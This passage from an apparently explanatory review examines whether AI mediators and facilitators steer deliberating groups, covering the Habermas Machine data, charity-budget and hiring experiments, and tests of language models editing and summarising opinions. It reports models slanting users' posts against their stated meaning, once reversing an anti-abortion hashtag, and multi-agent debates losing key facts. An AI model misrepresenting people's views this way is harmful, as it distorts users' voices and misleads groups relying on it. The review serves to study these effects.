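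This estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of slopes reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.04 to 0.25, so the same switch could move anything from 2% fewer members to 12.5% more. For comparison, the rises in support in the assembly ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. The two measures aren't identical, since someone can move towards "yes" without crossing the midpoint of the scale, but the interval includes effects large enough to matter in practice.

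The test also had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. If the true slope were 0.11, a study of this precision would produce a significant result only about 30% of the time. The slope would have to be about 0.21 for that chance to reach 80%. A non-significant result would therefore be likely even if the machine's slant had some influence.

Noise in the position score makes this worse. The scores of participants' written opinions correlated at 0.64 with the positions they stated on a rating scale, so the score measures something real but accounts for only 41% of the variation in the ratings. Random error in an explanatory variable makes its slope look flatter than it is. If half of the variation in the agree bias were noise, for example, a true slope of 0.22 would appear as 0.11. The main article doesn't estimate how noisy the agree bias is. Using several statements per group should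 cancel out some of the error, but all of them are compared with a single median from five short opinions, so an error in the median affects the whole score.

The agree bias also ignores how far a statement is from the median. A mediator whose statements fall just above the median in every group gets the same score as one whose statements fall far above it.

Other errors could make the slope too steep. If the members of a group happened to express more negative views than usual at the start, their median would be low and more of the machine's statements would count as leaning towards "yes". Those members would probably also rate the proposition a little higher an hour later, whatever the machine wrote. Even a clearly significant slope would not have proved that the machine was at fault, because a faithful mediator could also produce a positive slope. Where the supporters of a proposition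 have the better arguments, an accurate statement may lean their way and persuade the others.

### A slant that every group shares

The most serious problem is that a regression can only detect an influence that varies, and a shared mediator may have the same slant in every group. Even perfect measurements and thousands of groups would not solve this.

The mediator described earlier offers Groups A and B only statements from 6 to 9. These are all above the median opinion in both groups, so the agree bias is 1 in each. Both groups move towards the charge, but the agree bias can't correlate with the change in opinion because it doesn't vary. Tessler and colleagues' test works best on a machine that is slanted in some groups and fair in others, but that kind of machine matters least for convergence across groups.

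Differences between questions could help. Suppose the results looked like this, with invented numbers:

| Question | Agree bias in every group | Extra members who moved towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 12% |

A regression that pools the questions would give a slope of 0.30, but one with a separate term for each question would show no relationship, because those terms absorb all the differences between questions and leave only the differences between groups that discussed the same question. Tessler and colleagues don't say in the main article which kind they used.

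Its reported 124 degrees of freedom don't resolve the question. An ordinary regression with one explanatory variable and 124 degrees of freedom would have 126 data points, far fewer than the 309 complete rounds that Dong and colleagues counted. The researchers may have left out rounds with missing members, as they did in some other analyses, or used a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between groups or questions and whose degrees of freedom don't directly give the number of observations.

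Pooling the questions would not fully solve the problem either. If the slant differs from question to question, there are only nine independent comparisons, and a correlation based on nine points has to reach about 0.67 to be significant. The questions also differ in many other ways that could explain the results. For example, participants may have changed their views on prisons because the case for fewer prisoners was new to them, but not on Europe because they had heard the arguments for years.

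A more direct check would be to look at the average agree bias for each question. If the machine's statements leaned towards "yes" in most groups on prisons and asylum but not on Europe, that would strengthen the concern about a shared slant. If they leaned towards "no" on prisons while participants moved towards "yes", a slant along this axis would be unlikely to explain their shift. The main article reports the slope but not these averages. The opinions and statements are public, so another researcher could calculate the averages.

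### What the position axis leaves out

A statement can influence people without taking a more extreme position. In the two-number example above, texts at (3, 2) and (3, −2) both score 0.75, although they are as far apart as "yes" and "no".

A real embedding has hundreds more dimensions in which two texts can differ without affecting the score. These dimensions include much of a statement's framing, such as which reasons it gives and which objections it leaves out.

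One of the assembly's statements on prisons cites "much evidence to suggest that prison can have a negative effect on prisoners", and adds that prison does nothing for the wider community. A member of the group may have written this, and a single statement can't show what was typical. But the machine doesn't check facts, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, and if it made the same claim to many groups, it could persuade people in all of them. The position score might not reveal this, because a statement that favoured fewer prisoners for some other reason could get the same score.

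*habermas machine* calls this kind of embedding analysis "pretty ad hoc", but stresses that a mediator for high-stakes questions would need some demonstration of neutrality. Both points seem fair. Tessler and colleagues at least tested for a slant and published the data others need to test for it again.

The article describes no assembly group that had a different mediator or none, so nobody can tell how participants' views would have changed without this one. The experiment with human mediators doesn't provide this comparison, because its groups also read the machine's statements. Dong and colleagues mention that the public data contain rows from a "MOCK control condition" without agreement ratings, but they don't explain what the condition was.

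### Reanalyses and re-implementations

Dong and colleagues, including Michiel Bakker, one of the lead researchers on the original study, used the assembly data to examine a different worry. A mediator might win agreement with statements so vague that everyone can read their own view into them. Forty groups that signed such statements would seem to agree with one another while meaning different things.

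They define a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it would permit or prohibit in specific cases. For each case, they take the average verdict *x*, where 1 means that everyone thinks the statement permits the case and 0 means that nobody does, and compute 4*x*(1 − *x*). This is 0 when everyone gives the same clear verdict and 1 when the verdicts are evenly split. The statement's ambiguity score is the average over all cases. Scoring hundreds of statements this way would take many human raters, so Dong and colleagues had one language model invent the cases and the raters' identities, and another give the verdicts.

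In groups that began with both supporters and opponents, more ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones. The share of people who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness thus seems to have reduced enthusiasm without winning over opponents, which is evidence against the idea that the machine succeeded by writing empty statements.

The evidence is modest. Dong and colleagues compared their simulated raters with real people on 20 university speech policies, and the two rankings of ambiguity correlated at 0.48. They made no such comparison for the assembly's statements. They also ranked each statement against others on the same question, all written by the same machine, so the ranking would not show if every statement on asylum was rather vague. Similarly, the agree-bias test would not show a slant common to every group. And they studied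 how people rated the statements, not whether the statements changed their views on the question.

Other researchers have rebuilt the machine with newer models, but without human groups. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) implements it with Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, and uses language models to score the results. Raising the number of candidate statements from 1 to 50 brought no clear improvement. This fits the concern that extra drafts from one model add little variety, although the scores may miss differences that people would notice. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) adapts the procedure to AI agents that represent lawmakers, with positions taken from the lawmakers' votes and speeches.

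Neither study can show whether real groups would move in the same direction again. Nobody appears to have repeated the assembly with many human groups, the same nine questions, and either the original machine or a newer one. So both the evidence that groups with a shared AI mediator move in the same direction and the only test of whether the mediator's slant moved them come largely from the same 200 people.

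## Other randomised experiments and comparisons with human-led groups

Unlike the virtual assembly, several newer experiments allow a direct comparison between groups that discussed the same question with and without an AI. The AI systems in these experiments did less than the Habermas Machine does. They joined a live chat or prepared people for one, and nobody voted on a statement the AI had drafted. The results therefore apply only partly to a system that writes a group's conclusion.

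### A charity budget with and without a facilitator

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this steering directly. Groups of three strangers divided a budget among charities over three rounds, each with three charities from a list of nine. In each round, members privately proposed a split, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then each proposed a split again. The average of these final proposals was the group's decision. The researchers paid out $7,200 according to the decisions, giving more weight to groups whose members agreed.

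In one study, 68 groups had a different model as facilitator in each round (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), always with the same short prompt. In the other, 225 groups had Gemini 2.5 Flash as facilitator in two rounds, with a different prompt each time, and no facilitator in one round. The "summarising" prompt told the model to recap the discussion and point out common themes. The "problem-spotting" prompt listed ways in which discussions go wrong, such as agreeing without giving reasons, and told the model to step in when one occurred. Both prompts told it to stay neutral and not to introduce its own ideas.

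Facilitation did not bring group members closer together than discussion alone did. On a 100-point scale of agreement, groups gained 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising prompt and 26.4 with the problem-spotting prompt, and chance could easily explain the differences. Facilitation had little room to improve agreement, because more than half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in complete agreement.

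The groups' decisions did change. The Global Fund for Women, which invests in women-led organisations, received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting prompt than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising prompt. Parisi and colleagues report a P value below 0.001. An equal split would give each charity in a round 33.3%, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of an equal share. The effect in dollars was small. If every group in the second study had used the problem-spotting prompt instead of having no facilitator, the fund would have received roughly $115 less of the $6,281 paid out. The same proportion of a £300 million grant programme would be £5.5 million.

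The participants did not seem to notice any problem. At the end, they said they preferred the facilitated rounds, often because they felt that the facilitator had included everyone, although the number of messages each member sent was about as unequal as before. Satisfaction averaged 4.5 out of 5 with each prompt and with no facilitator.

### How firm the result is

Parisi and colleagues found the shift in an exploratory analysis of a study whose main purpose was to measure consensus. Nine charities and two prompts gave 18 comparisons, so one could look striking by chance. But this result's P value is below about 0.003, the threshold that a strict correction for 18 tests would require.

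The P value itself may be too small. Three people who have just discussed a budget tend to give nearly the same answer, so their answers contain little more information than one. Each charity came up once per group, so each average is based on about 75 groups, or 225 people. The researchers used a standard test for comparing two averages, but don't say whether it treated people or groups as independent. If it treated people as independent, and the members of each group agreed completely, the true margin of error would be 1.7 times as large as the one the test used. A P value of exactly 0.001 would then become about 0.06, though a much smaller one would still be convincing.

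Parisi and colleagues also compared both prompts with the same unfacilitated discussions, so the two results support each other less than they seem to. If those unfacilitated groups happened to be unusually generous to the fund, both prompts would appear to make groups less generous to it.

The study of three models gives a council choosing between suppliers little evidence on whether different models push groups in different directions, because each model facilitated only about 23 discussions of any given charity. Parisi and colleagues report that groups facilitated by Gemini gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than unfacilitated groups did. However, every round of the three-model study had a facilitator, so the unfacilitated groups must come from the other study, which had different participants.

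The setting was also unusual, because the participants had five minutes, had no personal interest in the outcome and mostly agreed from the start. People might resist a facilitator more on a subject they care about, such as asylum, or the facilitator's influence might build up over a longer process. Because no group had a human facilitator, we don't know whether a person who intervened at the same moments would have moved the money in the same way.

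### Does repeating outliers explain a common direction?

Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that facilitators shift decisions by repeating unusual proposals, which draws attention to them and makes them seem legitimate. In one discussion, a participant called Bear proposed giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to orphans' housing. Another, called Alligator, preferred to split everything between the animal charities but was willing to change. The facilitator restated both proposals and pointed out that Alligator's would leave the orphans with nothing. Bear then offered to raise each animal charity's share to 50%. The facilitator asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans, but it also asked twice whether the group was comfortable with 50, 50 and 0, and everyone agreed.

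This could easily happen in a single group, but it doesn't explain why many groups would move in the same direction. Suppose that two members of each group want to give a charity 30% and the third, an outlier, wants to give either 0% or 60%. Suppose also that repeating the outlier's proposal moves the group 5 points towards it. If low and high outliers are equally common, half the groups move down and half move up, so the average doesn't change and the groups become more different from one another. If 80% of the outliers are low, the average falls by 3 points. The mechanism can therefore move groups in a common direction only if outliers are more common on one side, and Parisi and colleagues don't show that they were for the Global Fund for Women.

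Their results also give a reason to doubt that repetition was the cause. The summarising prompt asks the model to restate what people have said, so it should have had the larger effect if repetition were responsible. Instead, the problem-spotting prompt did, although the 1.7-point difference may be due to chance.

Parisi and colleagues point out that facilitation shifted allocations most for the charities on which unfacilitated participants disagreed most. This fits their explanation, because such charities attract more outlying proposals, but chance would also produce the same pattern. When individual answers vary widely, averages vary more from sample to sample, so the gap between two averages tends to be larger even if facilitation has no effect.

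Another possible explanation is that the model supplies some of the numbers itself. In one transcript from the first study, GPT-5 mini opened with three "reasonable starting options" for splitting money between a rainforest charity, children in remote villages and aid to Sudan. One option, labelled "urgent need", gave half to Sudan, and a participant chose it without giving a reason. If the model offers similar options with similar labels to every group, it will push them in a similar direction whoever the members are. Both of Gemini's prompts barred it from introducing ideas, so if it followed them, this can't explain the result for the women's fund. An ordinary facilitator prompt might not include such a rule.

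Asking for reasons could have a similar effect. With the problem-spotting prompt, the model most often diagnosed agreement without justification (636 times). Some charities are easier to justify than others in a five-minute chat. Free eye surgery in India needs little explanation, but one participant in an unfacilitated group complained that "the women one is too vague for me". A facilitator that keeps asking for reasons may therefore favour charities with concrete results in every group. This is speculation, but unlike the repetition of outliers, it would push groups in a common direction whatever the mix of participants. This influence might even be good, but it would still be part of the mediator effect, because groups whose facilitator did not ask for reasons would have decided differently.

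### More agreement on right and wrong answers

When a question has a correct answer, we can check whether facilitation makes groups more accurate or only more alike. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring problem of this kind. Each of three candidates for a professorship had ten ratings. For each candidate, every member saw the same four ratings, plus two that the others couldn't see. Candidate A had the most "exceptional" ratings overall, but each member's own information favoured a different candidate, so the group could reliably identify A only by pooling its members' information.

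A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, GPT-5 sent messages to the whole group, and in the rest it wrote to each member privately. It could summarise the discussion, encourage quiet members to contribute, or argue against an emerging favourite. It did not know the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best. After the discussion, members voted separately.

| Result, out of 46 groups | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the whole group |
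|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members disagreed | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Córdova and colleagues report the first row directly, and the other two follow from their figures for unanimity. Facilitation raised the share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate from 33% to 57%. It also more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote, and participants in facilitated groups sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement with a choice.

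Much of the gain in accuracy seems to come from this increase in agreement. A group that split two to one counted as a failure even if the majority was right, so persuading the third member to join a correct majority made the group count as accurate. Among unanimous groups, 65% were right without a facilitator, 70% with private messages and 68% with messages to the whole group. A unanimous verdict was therefore about as likely to be right with a facilitator as without one. Groups with a facilitator reached more unanimous verdicts, including more wrong ones, though the increase in wrong verdicts is small enough to be due to chance.

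Facilitation probably also helped the groups reason. Members shared an average of 2.3 of the privately held ratings for A when the facilitator addressed the whole group, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator. If groups agree on A because they have pooled more facts, their convergence is justified.

The experiment can't fully distinguish this good reason from a slant, because the correct candidate appears to have been labelled A in every group. A facilitator that tended to favour the first candidate would also have raised the success rate. Nothing suggests that GPT-5 did this, although one result is slightly odd. In 11 facilitated groups, the information available to each member after the discussion did not single out A as the best candidate, yet six of these groups unanimously chose A. Without a facilitator, one of eight such groups did. These numbers are far too small to support a conclusion.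 Varying the best candidate's label across groups would have separated the two explanations.

Córdova and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong votes went to B and how many to C. If unfacilitated groups, when wrong, chose B and C equally often, while facilitated groups nearly always chose B, that would suggest that facilitation pushed groups toward the same wrong answer, an effect not visible in the accuracy figures.

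One of the facilitator's methods, arguing against the option a group is starting to favour, works against a common push across groups. It moves each group away from its own favourite, so the effects may cancel out over many groups even if each is strong. But the model still selects which rival option to defend, and if it argues for the same one in every group, some common push will remain.

### A common shift with and without AI

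Groups sometimes shift in the same direction when no AI is involved. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 people in the United States to 391 groups of three, each discussing one of three policies, in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. Everyone first read the same short briefing and rated the policy from 1 to 7. For the next seven minutes, some chatted with an AI that asked them about their reasons, their assumptions and what an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The groups then talked for ten minutes with no AI present and rated the policy again.

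Average support for live facial recognition by the police fell by 0.34 points, and support for requiring some recipients of Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, to work, study or do community service fell by 0.33. Each drop is equivalent to nearly 6 points on a 100-point scale. Support for ending federal funding of public broadcasters hardly changed. Li and colleagues found that the direction of these changes did not differ between people who had used the AI, those who had reflected in writing and those who had watched the video.

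People in the control group, who had only watched a video, moved too. Without that group, an observer might easily have blamed the AI for the shift, or the researchers might have needed an indirect test to defend it. In the formula for the mediator effect, most of the change belongs to *a*(*q*), the part common to all groups. The rises of 5 to 15 percentage points in the virtual assembly could also be largely of this kind, although one figure is a change in average ratings and the other a change in the share of people who agree.

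The AI may have made so little difference to the outcome because it led people to consider arguments that they would otherwise have heard from each other a few minutes later. After the seven minutes of preparation, 30% of those who had talked to the AI had changed their rating, compared with 17% of those who had watched the video. The video watchers then changed their ratings more during the discussion, and by the end both sets of participants had moved about equally far from their initial ratings.

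Li and colleagues conclude from the equal amounts of movement that the AI does not systematically steer people. That inference is weak on its own, because the average amount of movement is the same whether 50 people move up a point and 50 move down, or all 100 move up a point. Their finding about direction is more relevant, but with only about 130 people per policy in each condition, a difference of a few points on a 100-point scale would be hard to detect.

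The result is reassuring about an AI that asks questions before a discussion. It is much less informative about an AI that writes a group's statement or proposes a budget, because the AI tested here never passed one member's views to another and was absent when the group talked. Parisi and colleagues found a shift with a system that did take part in the discussion. Its involvement may explain the different result, though their participants also faced a different kind of question.

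In these unmediated discussions, the gap between the most extreme members of each group narrowed by 0.37 points in the control condition and by 0.56 points among people who had talked to the AI. Groups whose members all began on the same side became more extreme, by 0.32 points on average, while groups that contained both supporters and opponents hardly did (0.04 points). Without a mediator, then, a group of supporters and a group of opponents would tend to move apart. A mediator that prevented this would make the groups' conclusions more alike even if it favoured neither side.

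### Human discussion leaders

In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of the public reads balanced briefing material and discusses it in small groups, each with a trained human moderator. Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn examined many of these polls and did not find that groups routinely homogenised (members' views converged) or polarised (the group moved further towards the side it started on). The moderators, the balanced material and the mixture of views in each group may all help to explain why these groups differ from the like-minded ones in the self-reflection trial.

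Measures of homogenisation and polarisation would not detect a shift shared by every group. If support for a charge per mile rose from 40 to 50 in each group and members stayed as far apart as before, neither measure would change. Shared briefing material could produce such a shift. Li and colleagues cite research by Goodin and Niemeyer, which found that members of citizens' juries changed their minds more while gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussion.

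Human leaders can also influence what a group decides. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu found this in a field experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe, where discussion leaders were randomly assigned to public meetings.

Replacing an AI with people would therefore not remove the mediator effect, but different leaders' effects would partly cancel out. Suppose that five leaders shift support for a charge per mile by +8, −5, +2, −6 and +6 points. If each leads a fifth of the meetings, the national average moves by only 1 point, but if the first leader runs every meeting, it moves by 8. Using one AI system for every group is similar to picking one of the five at random to run every meeting. The choice would not favour either side in advance, but the error would typically be about 6 points instead of 1.

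The remaining 1 point in the example is the average push of the five leaders, and recruiting more leaders like them would not cancel it out. This average could be large if the leaders shared a background, and an AI system might then even steer groups less than they do. Whether one AI makes groups converge more than many human leaders would therefore depends on how its push compares with the leaders' average push, and none of these experiments measures both.

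The available comparisons of AI with human facilitators don't test whether one mediator steers many groups toward the same conclusions. Córdova and colleagues cite an experiment by Alsobay and others that found no significant difference between facilitation by a language model and by participants given that role, who were not trained facilitators. The human mediators in the Habermas Machine experiments weren't professionals either, and their groups also read the machine's statements. An organiser choosing between forty trained facilitators and one AI system therefore can't yet tell which would keep the overall result closer to what the groups would have decided on their own.

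## Tests of language models without human groups

Recruiting forty groups, with a trained facilitator for each, is slow and expensive, whereas a language model can rewrite thousands of texts in an afternoon. Several research teams have therefore tested models without human groups. They ask a model to edit or summarise texts that people wrote, then measure how the output differs from the original. Because every model receives the same texts, differences in the output come from the model, its instructions or chance, and not from differences between participants.

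### Nine models edit the same posts

Tsirtsis and colleagues, who devised the invisible-neighbour model, also measured the slants of nine real language models from the Gemma, GPT, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. Each model turned single-sentence arguments from the web into social media posts and improved posts that people had written on Twitter. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and school uniforms. The researchers told the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning". They worded each request in three ways and collected five answers to each wording.

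The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with the average embedding of human texts in favour and the average of human texts against. They averaged the results of five embedding models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. This measure is probably more reliable than the position score in the virtual assembly, which relied on one embedding model and two reference texts. The measure put 87% of the human Twitter posts and 90% of the human arguments on the correct side. The slant of an edit is the edited text's score minus the original's. One mildly feminist post scored 0.70 and Llama 3.1 8B's more enthusiastic version scored 0.97, a slant of 0.27.

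The main analysis counts only edits that stayed on the writer's side of the issue, because few people would share a post that contradicted their views. Even so, Gemma 3 12B had a statistically significant slant on all six Twitter topics. It moved posts in favour of abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. The other models showed much the same pattern, though the slant wasn't significant for a few combinations of model and topic.

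Tsirtsis and colleagues also report how often an edit reversed a text's position. The table gives these rates for one model from each family. The first figure in each cell is the share of "against" texts that became "in favour", and the second is the share of "in favour" texts that became "against".

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
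| Feminism | 61% / 0% | 52% / 1% | 19% / 1% | 59% / 1% | 30% / 1% |
| Gun control | 32% / 0% | 28% / 2% | 21% / 1% | 32% / 3% | 18% / 2% |
| Donald Trump | 8% / 8% | 9% / 10% | 4% / 3% | 12% / 9% | 5% / 4% |
| Death penalty | 0% / 22% | 1% / 21% | 2% / 11% | 2% / 23% | 1% / 17% |
| Atheism | 1% / 19% | 2% / 17% | 4% / 2% | 4% / 19% | 2% / 5% |

On nine of the 13 topics, the more common direction of change was the same for all nine models. On the other four (atheism, Trump, cloning and school uniforms), one or two models differed from the rest. If each model's direction were a coin toss, all nine would match on a given topic once in 256 times.

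Every model also leaned towards nuclear energy, so these slants aren't simply left-wing. Tone may explain part of the pattern. The researchers asked for posts that were improved, more polished or more engaging, and a model may respond by removing anger. If posts against feminism tend to be angrier than posts in favour, a calmer version will score as more favourable to feminism even if its meaning hasn't changed. The slant on atheism would fit this explanation because, judging by the published examples, the mocking posts are often in favour of atheism, while many of the posts against it are warm expressions of faith.

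Tone can't account for everything, however. Llama 3.1 8B turned a post with the hashtag "AbortionIsMurder" into one with the hashtag "ProChoice". Tsirtsis and colleagues chose such examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how many of the changes a human reader would recognise. Some of the changes are surely scoring errors, and the researchers recommend checking the scores with human participants.

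A model's stated opinions only partly predict how it will slant the text it edits. The researchers had models complete the sentence "Regarding [topic], I believe that" and compared the answers with the models' edits. For the Twitter topics, using one model from each family, stated opinion and editing slant correlated at 0.41, so the first accounts for about 17% of the variation in the second. The correlation is less certain than its P value (below 0.05) suggests, because the five models resemble one another, so their 30 combinations with the six topics contain less information than 30 independent cases would. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but edited posts against it. If a supplier tells a council that its model gives balanced answers to a political questionnaire, that does not show the model will treat residents' opinions evenly.

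Editing one person's post is also a narrower task than drafting a group statement, which has to combine several opinions. The results apply most directly to a mediator that edits each resident's contribution before passing it on. A resident who opposed the charge per mile would surely protest if the edited version supported it, but residents in every town might not notice a change from "this is unfair to villages" to "villages may need some help".

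### A slant from one line of instructions

The company that runs a model can change its slant without retraining it. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B to adopt increasingly conservative viewpoints, its slant in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. Their audit of X is more surprising because the instruction responsible doesn't mention abortion or any political position, whereas the instructions to Gemma asked for one.

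X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which Grok, xAI's model, adds context to someone else's post. X has published Grok's instructions for this feature, so the researchers could run them on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. They ran each post five times, and Grok produced three one-sentence claims each time, for a total of 1,170 claims. They used GPT-5.4 to classify each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

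For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the writer's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the writer's side and 4% opposed it. The estimated gap in support was 24 percentage points (95% interval, 9 to 38) in a statistical model that allows for repeated claims about the same post.

The instructions contain four guidelines, and the researchers removed them one at a time. Under the third, Grok should offer "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about unpopular views.) Adding this guideline to the other three widened the gap in support by 20 points. Only this guideline significantly increased both that gap and the smaller gap in opposition, and without it neither gap was statistically significant.

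The audit is limited to posts from 2016 on a single topic, and it relied on an AI judge, GPT-5.4, to classify the claims. But the comparison between guidelines is more reliable than the estimate of the overall slant, because most of the judge's errors would affect answers with and without the third line similarly.

Grok's slant was the opposite of the one the nine models showed when they edited posts about abortion. The models and tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that instructions outweigh training, but it does show that a slant shared by several models may not persist under an operator's instructions. Two councils whose mediators run on the same model could get opposite slants if their instructions differ. A supplier who tells its mediator to "challenge conventional thinking" might also tilt the statements of forty towns on a subject nobody considered when writing that instruction.

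### Summaries of many people's opinions

Summarising a debate comes closer to drafting a group statement, because the model has to choose whose points to keep. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five language models summarise European Parliament debates, then compared what each summary attributed to each speaker with the actual speech. Ordinary measures of summary quality score the text as a whole, so a summary that reverses a speaker's position can still score highly.

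All five models represented speakers less accurately if the speakers spoke in the middle of a debate or in a language other than English. The summaries represented speakers from left-of-centre parties more accurately than others, mainly because they omitted more of the other speakers' points rather than distorting them.

Of these gaps, the political one could push all forty towns the same way. The gap related to the order of contributions wouldn't if that order is random, because the residents whose contributions land in the middle will favour the charge per mile in some towns and oppose it in others. Losing their points still makes each statement less accurate. The order would push the towns in a common direction if the software always listed contributions as they arrived and city residents usually replied first.

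Cunningham and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" made no difference. They also had the models summarise each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and then combine the summaries. This substantially reduced the disadvantage of speaking in the middle for all five models, but the political and language gaps persisted, and those matter more for convergence across groups.

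It isn't clear why left-of-centre speakers did better. The models may favour these speakers' positions, or their points may be easier to condense. A town's residents would lose out either way, though the second cause might not carry over from professional politicians to members of the public.

The finding in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* that summaries serve self-described minorities less well than other people comes from a much larger comparison of 18 models, which used 3,000 opinions collected from Americans on ten questions. To score so many summaries, the researchers had 4,500 other people each write an opinion and rate a summary, then trained a small model to predict these ratings. Its predictions correlated at 0.48 with people's actual ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model they tried as a judge. A correlation of 0.48 is good enough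 to compare averages over thousands of ratings, but it is little help in judging whether any single summary is fair.

The measure is also likely to give minorities lower scores even when a summary is proportional, because it rates how well the text captures one person's opinion. Suppose a tenth of a town's residents want more buses, and a 200-word summary gives their view 20 words. They will probably feel less well represented than a majority whose view gets 120. Lower scores for minorities therefore do not prove that a model gave them less than their share, although organisers may reasonably want every substantial objection to be recognisable, however few people hold it.

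AI judges can add their own bias. Low and colleagues first tested their prompts for Habermolt with a small GPT model as the only judge, on a mixture of statements by GPT and Gemini. The results varied considerably depending on which model had written each statement. They then switched to two judges and had Gemini write all the statements. An organiser who asks one language model to certify that another is neutral should expect the same problem.

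### How alike are models from different suppliers?

In the earlier example, five human discussion leaders pushed in different directions, and their effects partly cancelled out. The editing results allow a similar calculation for five language models. The net change is the share of "against" texts that came out "in favour" minus the share of "in favour" texts that came out "against". On feminism, it was 60 points for Gemma 3 12B, 50 for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 58 for Ministral 3 8B and 29 for Qwen3 8B. If each model served a fifth of the towns, the average would still be 43 points, because all five net changes were towards "in favour". On Donald Trump, the net changes were small and ran in both directions, so the average would be less than one point.

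The models differ more in the size of their slants than in their direction. Across all topics, the net changes for Gemma 3 12B and GPT-5.6 Luna correlate at 0.88, although Luna's are less than half as large on average. A council could therefore reduce a slant by choosing its supplier carefully, but couldn't count on a second supplier to balance the first. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the models resemble one another because developers trained them on largely overlapping internet data.

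This estimate probably overstates the resemblance somewhat. All the models edited the same texts and the same classifiers scored them, so any quirk in the scoring would make the models look more alike. The published rates are also given by topic, not by post, so they do not show whether two models change the same people's posts. If they do, switching to another supplier's model would not help a resident whose opinion the first model misrepresented.

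A trial of two mediators shows only the difference between their effects, so organisers who compared two suppliers this way would also miss any slant that both shared.

### Groups of AI agents

On a platform like Habermolt, where agents deliberate for their users, the agents can run on the same model as well as share a mediator. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to facts and opinions when such agents talk to one another. They gave each agent some of the facts about a disputed question and a starting position of yes or no. The questions came from 710 moral dilemmas posted on Reddit and 1,044 news stories, and the agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5.

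Over three rounds of discussion, the agents' positions converged, and the groups lost between 22% and 72% of the facts that mattered most to the question, depending on the model and on which agents could communicate. Discussion itself caused much of the loss. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of these facts when they could all see one another's messages, compared with 19% when they wrote for three rounds without seeing them.

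The majority's final position usually matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. The match rate ranged from 59% to 76%, and was mostly 65% or higher. Some matches on a yes-or-no question would occur by chance. If the model and the groups each said yes 70% of the time independently, they would match in 58% of cases. The pull towards the model's own answer therefore looks moderate, but it would be the same in every town that used the model. Agents representing a town that opposed the charge might drift towards the same verdict as agents representing a town that favoured it.

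Mixing models seemed to help preserve facts. On the news stories, groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept about 60% of the critical facts, while groups that combined three versions of GPT kept 36%. Wan and colleagues conclude that mixing model families slows the loss of facts but doesn't stop it. But their other results suggest that the choice of models mattered more than the mixture. Groups of only Gemini 3 agents kept 62% to 65%, and groups of only Qwen 3.5 agents kept 70% to 72%, both more than the mixed groups. Adding Gemini and Qwen to a group of GPT agents may help mainly because those models lose fewer facts.

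Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, offers a mathematical account of how a slight preference can settle a whole group's decision. Agents choose between two options, which count as −1 and +1, see one another's choices and choose again. In the simplest version, with many identical agents, the average choice *m* changes as follows:

next *m* = tanh((*J* × *m* + *h*) / *T*)

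Here *J* is the strength of conformity, *h* is the model's built-in preference and *T* is the randomness of its answers. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1. When *h* is 0.05, *T* is 1 and the agents start evenly divided, a *J* of 0.5 makes the average settle at about 0.1, which means 55% of the agents choose the preferred option. If *J* is 1.5, the average settles at about 0.88, and 94% choose it.

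With conformity alone, the members of each group would agree, but about half of the groups would settle on each option. Most groups choose the same option because of the shared preference. In real groups of a few agents, chance plays a larger role and the effect of conformity grows more gradually.

Okawa tested mixtures of models in groups of three agents choosing between two meaningless symbols, while adjusting how strongly the models preferred one of them. When all three agents ran on the same model, the average final choice ranged from −0.7 to 0.5. When the groups combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek, it ranged from −0.5 to 0.2. Mixing models weakened the biased agreement, but a choice between symbols isn't much like a choice between policies. In more realistic tasks, such as choosing investments, Okawa mixed agents with different levels of randomness instead of different models.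 This also reduced bias, and an operator could do it without a second supplier. Mixing randomness levels hasn't been shown to work on contested political questions.

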